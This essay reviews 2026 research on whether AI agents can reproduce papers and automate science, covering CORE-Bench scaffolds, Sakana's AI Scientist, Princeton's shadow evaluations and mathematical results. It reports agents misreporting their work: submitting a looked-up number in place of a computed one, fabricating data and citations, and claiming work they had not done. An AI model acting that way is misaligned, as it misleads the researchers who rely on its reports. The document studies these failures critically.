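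A strong model can need no task-specific changes and still depend heavily on its scaffold. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes work by Bandel and colleagues, who compared five models and five agent designs on six benchmarks without fitting the agents to any of them. The choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of design, at least among closed-source models. But such an average can hide a bad match between one model and one scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that on some benchmarks, changing the scaffold can change which models look best.

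### Why GPT-5.4 did badly in CORE-Agent

Nadgir and colleagues searched the logs for what agents did when a paper's code failed. Agents that found the cause and fixed only that succeeded 95.2% of the time, while those that gave up on the original code and wrote their own succeeded 67.8% of the time. The gap was about the same on the 26 papers where both approaches occurred, which suggests it doesn't arise just because agents rewrite code more often on harder papers. Agents in Codex CLI made targeted fixes 82% of the time, compared with 49% for those in CORE-Agent.

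One task shows how the model and the scaffold interact. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 found that the links to a paper's data pointed to a missing folder. It left them broken, searched the web for the published result and submitted a number from a different experimental condition. Opus 4.6 had a similar problem in the same scaffold, but it repaired the links, ran the code and passed. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 traced a crash to an overlong file path, changed one setting and got the right answer.

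CORE-Agent also led models to read more answers off images. GPT-5.4 did this in 56% of its runs with CORE-Agent and 1% of its runs with Codex CLI. Answers read from figures were correct 93% of the time after the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent read a figure as a fallback.

Kapoor had suggested two explanations for Opus 4.5's much better score in Claude Code: Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with its own scaffold, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Either could apply to GPT-5.4. But tuning to Codex CLI probably explains only part of its poor result, because at high effort GPT-5.4 scored 84.6% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, compared with 97.4% in Codex CLI. Neither explanation predicts that Opus 4.6 would get every task right in CORE-Agent. Nadgir and colleagues conclude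 that the effects of model and scaffold can't be cleanly separated.

### What is left of the argument

The post's claim that total cost matters more than whether a system works unmodified holds up well. Its expectation that modest adaptation would turn a general agent into a useful specialist has fared worse. For CORE-Bench, the useful agents came mostly from better models in general coding tools. Generality mattered because it lowered the cost of adaptation.

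If companies do tune models to their own scaffolds, they can also adapt those models more easily than other developers can. Kapoor expects this to give model makers more influence over the products built on their models, at the expense of independent developers.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to generality in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025. They argue that AI's capabilities can be general but that making them useful is largely specific to each domain. They are "extremely skeptical" that agents will be drop-in replacements for workers and expect AI's impact to come through "millions of boring little business process adaptations and policy tweaks" over decades.

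This seems to conflict with the 2024 post, which played down generality because adapting an agent took little effort. The later essay says generality is not enough because adaptation is slow. The two are compatible if they refer to different kinds of adaptation, since the post considers only days of programming, while the essay includes training staff, reorganising work and changing rules. A journal might need a week to set up an agent that reruns authors' code, and much longer to decide what happens to a submission when the agent fails to reproduce its results.

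## Whether reproducing papers is a step to automating science

Kapoor and Narayanan had the AI Scientist in mind when they wrote that automated science wasn't within reach. Sakana AI released this system in August 2024 and called it "the first comprehensive system for fully automatic scientific discovery". It used language models to propose an idea in machine learning, write and run the code, write a paper about the results and review that paper.

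The AI as Normal Technology post's two main criticisms were that Sakana's system had no checks for novelty, so its papers could repeat earlier work, and that no human had reviewed the papers. The first criticism was too strong, because Sakana's paper describes a literature search meant to discard ideas that others had already published. The second was fair, since the developers themselves reported invented citations and fabricated data, as Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) note in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

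Sakana then built a second version that, unlike the 2024 system, did not need a human-written template for each experiment. It submitted three of the new system's papers to human reviewers at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. *Nature* published a paper on the work in March 2026.

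One of Sakana's three papers passed review, which is a real result, but a workshop sets a lower bar than the main conference, and peer review is noisy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that when the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. They add that developers can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. Sakana did at least report its two rejections.

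### The charge of flawed science

The post also says that visions of automated science "lead to flawed science", but doesn't explain how. Kapoor and Narayanan had made the argument in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* in June 2024. That essay is mostly about scientists who use machine learning to make predictions. Its main evidence is leakage, an error in which a model gets information during training that it shouldn't have, so it does well on the test but can't predict anything new. They count about 650 affected papers in 30 fields. In political science, for example, researchers claimed to predict civil wars with well over 90% accuracy, but this result turned out to be due to leakage.

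Kapoor and Narayanan mainly blame hype for these errors. Researchers who expect AI to work keep adjusting a model that does badly but don't question one that does well, and their published results then raise other people's expectations. The count is good evidence that such errors are common, but the evidence that hype causes them is weaker. It is largely the pair's own observations and what frustrated colleagues have told them. The pressure to publish positive results, which Kapoor and Narayanan also mention, could produce many of the same errors.

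Whether agents that do the research themselves write honest and correct papers is a separate question. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers. Nine agents each attempted every follow-up, and 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed an integrity check. In 90 cases the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't.

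The check was strict, since one fault was enough to fail a paper, and there were no human-written follow-ups to compare with. Six of the nine agents failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have helped it, as models tend to favour their own output. The charge was therefore true of most of these agents, but it may soon stop being true.

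### A necessary condition

Siegel and colleagues provide a reason for thinking that automated science was out of reach in 2024. They write that agents must be able to reproduce existing results before they can automate research, partly because new research often requires rerunning earlier methods for comparison. Together with the benchmark scores, this gives a simple argument:

1. An agent that can automate research can reproduce existing results.
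2. In 2024, agents mostly could not reproduce existing results.
3. So in 2024, agents could not automate research.

The argument is valid, and its second premise was true when the post was published. That premise stopped being true once agents had solved CORE-Bench, at least for papers whose code is in good order. This removes this reason for thinking science can't yet be automated, but it doesn't show that it can be. Under the first premise, reproduction is necessary for research, but it may not be sufficient, so agents that can reproduce papers may still be unable to do research.

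The first premise also applies only to fields where research means running code on data. A mathematician can prove a new theorem without running anybody's code, so a low score on CORE-Bench would be weak evidence that AI can't do mathematics.

### Anthropic's reading of the benchmark

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, also calls reproduction a prerequisite for original research. It presents the rise from roughly 20% to saturation in fifteen months as one of several signs that AI is getting closer to developing its own successors. Anthropic doesn't treat reproduction as sufficient, since it says that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

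Its strongest example is an April 2026 experiment on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method closes:

share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers and a group of Claude-powered agents tried to close the gap between how well a weak supervisor does by itself and how well a strong model does when trained on correct answers. The researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents spent ten times as long. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

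Anthropic calls this experiment an open-ended research project, while Kirgis and colleagues classify it as automatically verifiable because every attempt produced a score that the agents could try to raise. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the agents could choose their method but not what counted as success. The dispute is about whether research without such a score is much harder for the agents.

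Anthropic also has some evidence on judgement. It took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course in a session with Claude, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestions with the human's. It preferred the model's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The increase is more informative than the percentages themselves, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly.

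### Two research questions, six days each

The Princeton team used what it calls shadow evaluations to test agents on research that has no fixed score. An agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the paper's results online, and the graders have spent months on the question.

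Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about whether a language model's persona can be broken into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about how to build an alarm that detects when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become materially less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with $3,000 in model credits, separate funds for computing and full access to the web. It had five days, which the team extended to six.

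The authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"). From the logs, the team identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what publishable research requires. They relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, and the TabPFN agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of its kind could work.
- They responded to criticism without creativity. An AI reviewer they could consult never recommended acceptance, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
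- They didn't backtrack far enough. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours and never looked for another, with more than four days left.
- They managed their resources badly, finishing with over half of their model credits unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers broke the page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed broken GPU environments without help, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first hypotheses also resembled those the original authors started with.

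These are largely the skills that CORE-Bench measures, and the earlier model Opus 4.6 had already solved every task on the corrected version. The study is direct evidence that an agent can reproduce papers, as automating science requires, and still fail at research.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to mislead. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had been told to check their work and caught all five. Lee and colleagues found the same model much less trustworthy. All 15 of its papers failed their integrity check, nine of them partly because the model claimed work it hadn't done. The instruction to check may explain some of the difference. The definitions may too, since Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception, while Lee and colleagues also counted careless mismatches.

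To test whether OpenClaw had caused the poor results, the team ran the TabPFN question again with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent did better by finding a real dataset, but it again ran experiments too small to settle the question and contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget, this time by spending too quickly, and used all $3,000 in just over two days. Scaffolds can change scores a great deal, so one repeat on one question is only modest evidence that OpenClaw wasn't the problem.

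Two papers is a very small sample, as the team acknowledges. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Members of the core team are known for arguing that runaway AI progress is unlikely soon. They disclosed this, recruited collaborators with other views and released the reviews. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so the grades compare six days of an agent's work with months of human work. The lack of a direct comparison matters less when judging the agent's decision to stop with time and money left.

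### Newer models on open-ended work

Both models have since been overtaken. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a model's failure is evidence only about that model on that date, and they mention this study as an example. Results from October and November 2026 partly support this.

For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. An agent gets the kind of brief a supervisor might give at the start of a project and has up to ten hours to produce numerical results and a paper. It passes if the numbers are right and the paper meets the requirements the physicist considers essential, as graded by another AI agent. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7.1% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 23.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 27.4%.

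That is fast progress from a low level. Opus 5.5, the best agent, got the numbers right in 77 of its 168 attempts, but 31 of those 77 still failed because they didn't meet the physicist's other requirements, which a program can't check.

You et al. also reviewed GPT-6 Astra's failures by hand. In 48% of them, the agent had not reasoned rigorously enough, for instance by testing a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. In 34%, it lacked an expert's sense of what was important. A lack of physics knowledge was rarely the cause. These weaknesses resemble those the Princeton team found in older models. The review also found that nine of the 168 attempts had failed only because of grading errors.

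The follow-ups set by Lee and colleagues were even more open-ended, because nobody had done the research yet. None of the 135 papers met every condition. That result overstates the failure, since 128 of them lacked adequate files or records that the task required, and GPT-6 Astra satisfied 84% of the individual items in the scientists' rubrics. But 83 papers also missed the scientific targets, a more serious failure.

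### Where answers can be checked

In mathematics, AI has gone far beyond what the 2024 post considered possible. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) recounts that in August a staff member asked an unreleased Claude model to seriously attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero. The model did not prove it, but according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, it showed that more than 66% of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from about 42% previously. In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

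AI produced other results in the same year. Even a sceptical essay from August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), lists two AI-derived results in cryptanalysis (the study of how to break codes) and an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. OpenAI has also said the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof resolved more than 100 other open problems, but it had not published these results when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in September.

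So the claim that automated science isn't within reach no longer holds for problems whose answers can be checked. These results also count against the simple reading of the Princeton study, that agents lack creativity or can't abandon a bad idea. Claude started with more than 600 ideas for the Riemann hypothesis, and most of them must have led nowhere. But a famous open problem has a precise statement, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a proposed proof, whereas the Princeton agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

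One comparison suggests that this difference matters. ScientistTwo, a Google system, uses Opus 4.8 for coding and experiments, the model whose two papers the original authors rejected. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, it improved on the published method in 86 of 107 machine learning problems, and human reviewers judged a sample of its papers to be comparable to accepted conference papers. They conclude that a better system can overcome a model's apparent limits. But every problem also came with a dataset and a program that scored the result, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the better system from the effect of having these.

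The line between checkable and open-ended work isn't sharp, even in mathematics. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended. In one case in kinetic theory, a human reviewer noticed that a statement Lean had accepted was true only because a class of objects it referred to contained nothing but the zero function.

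Some open-ended work could also become checkable if an AI could review research reliably. Kirgis and colleagues point out that such a reviewer could be used to train better researchers. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but both papers they reviewed were bad, so this doesn't show whether they would have recognised a good one.

Gusev and Bernal Neira worked without such a reviewer. They gave groups of agents a topic, some literature and an instruction to keep making progress, but no ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major error in what they had checked, but they estimate that checking everything would take months.

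### What a hundredfold speedup is worth

If AI speeds up only some parts of research, the remaining parts limit the overall gain. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, their 2026 essay on the study. If many bottlenecks remain, they write, even a hundredfold speedup of the parts suited to AI would bring only "a small speedup" overall. They cite Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering:

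overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. For s = 100, the results are:

| Share AI can speed up (p) | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 95% | 16.8 |
| 99% | 50.3 |

The size of the speedup therefore depends on p, the share of the work that AI can't speed up, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic suggests that setting the direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If AI sped up everything else a hundredfold, research would go about 10 to 50 times faster. Kapoor and Narayanan expect more of the work to be hard to automate. If p were 50%, even an infinitely fast AI could only double the pace.

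Reproducing papers is a small part of most research. If a scientist spends a tenth of their time on it, an agent that halves that time, roughly what the Princeton team measured, would make their work as a whole about 5% faster. An agent that reproduced papers instantly would make it 11% faster. That is useful, but most of the benefit may come from checks that nobody has time to do now. The estimates above leave those out because they assume a fixed amount of work.

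The formula also leaves out new work that AI creates. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. If p is 95% and checking adds 5% of the original working time, the overall speedup falls from about 17 to 9.
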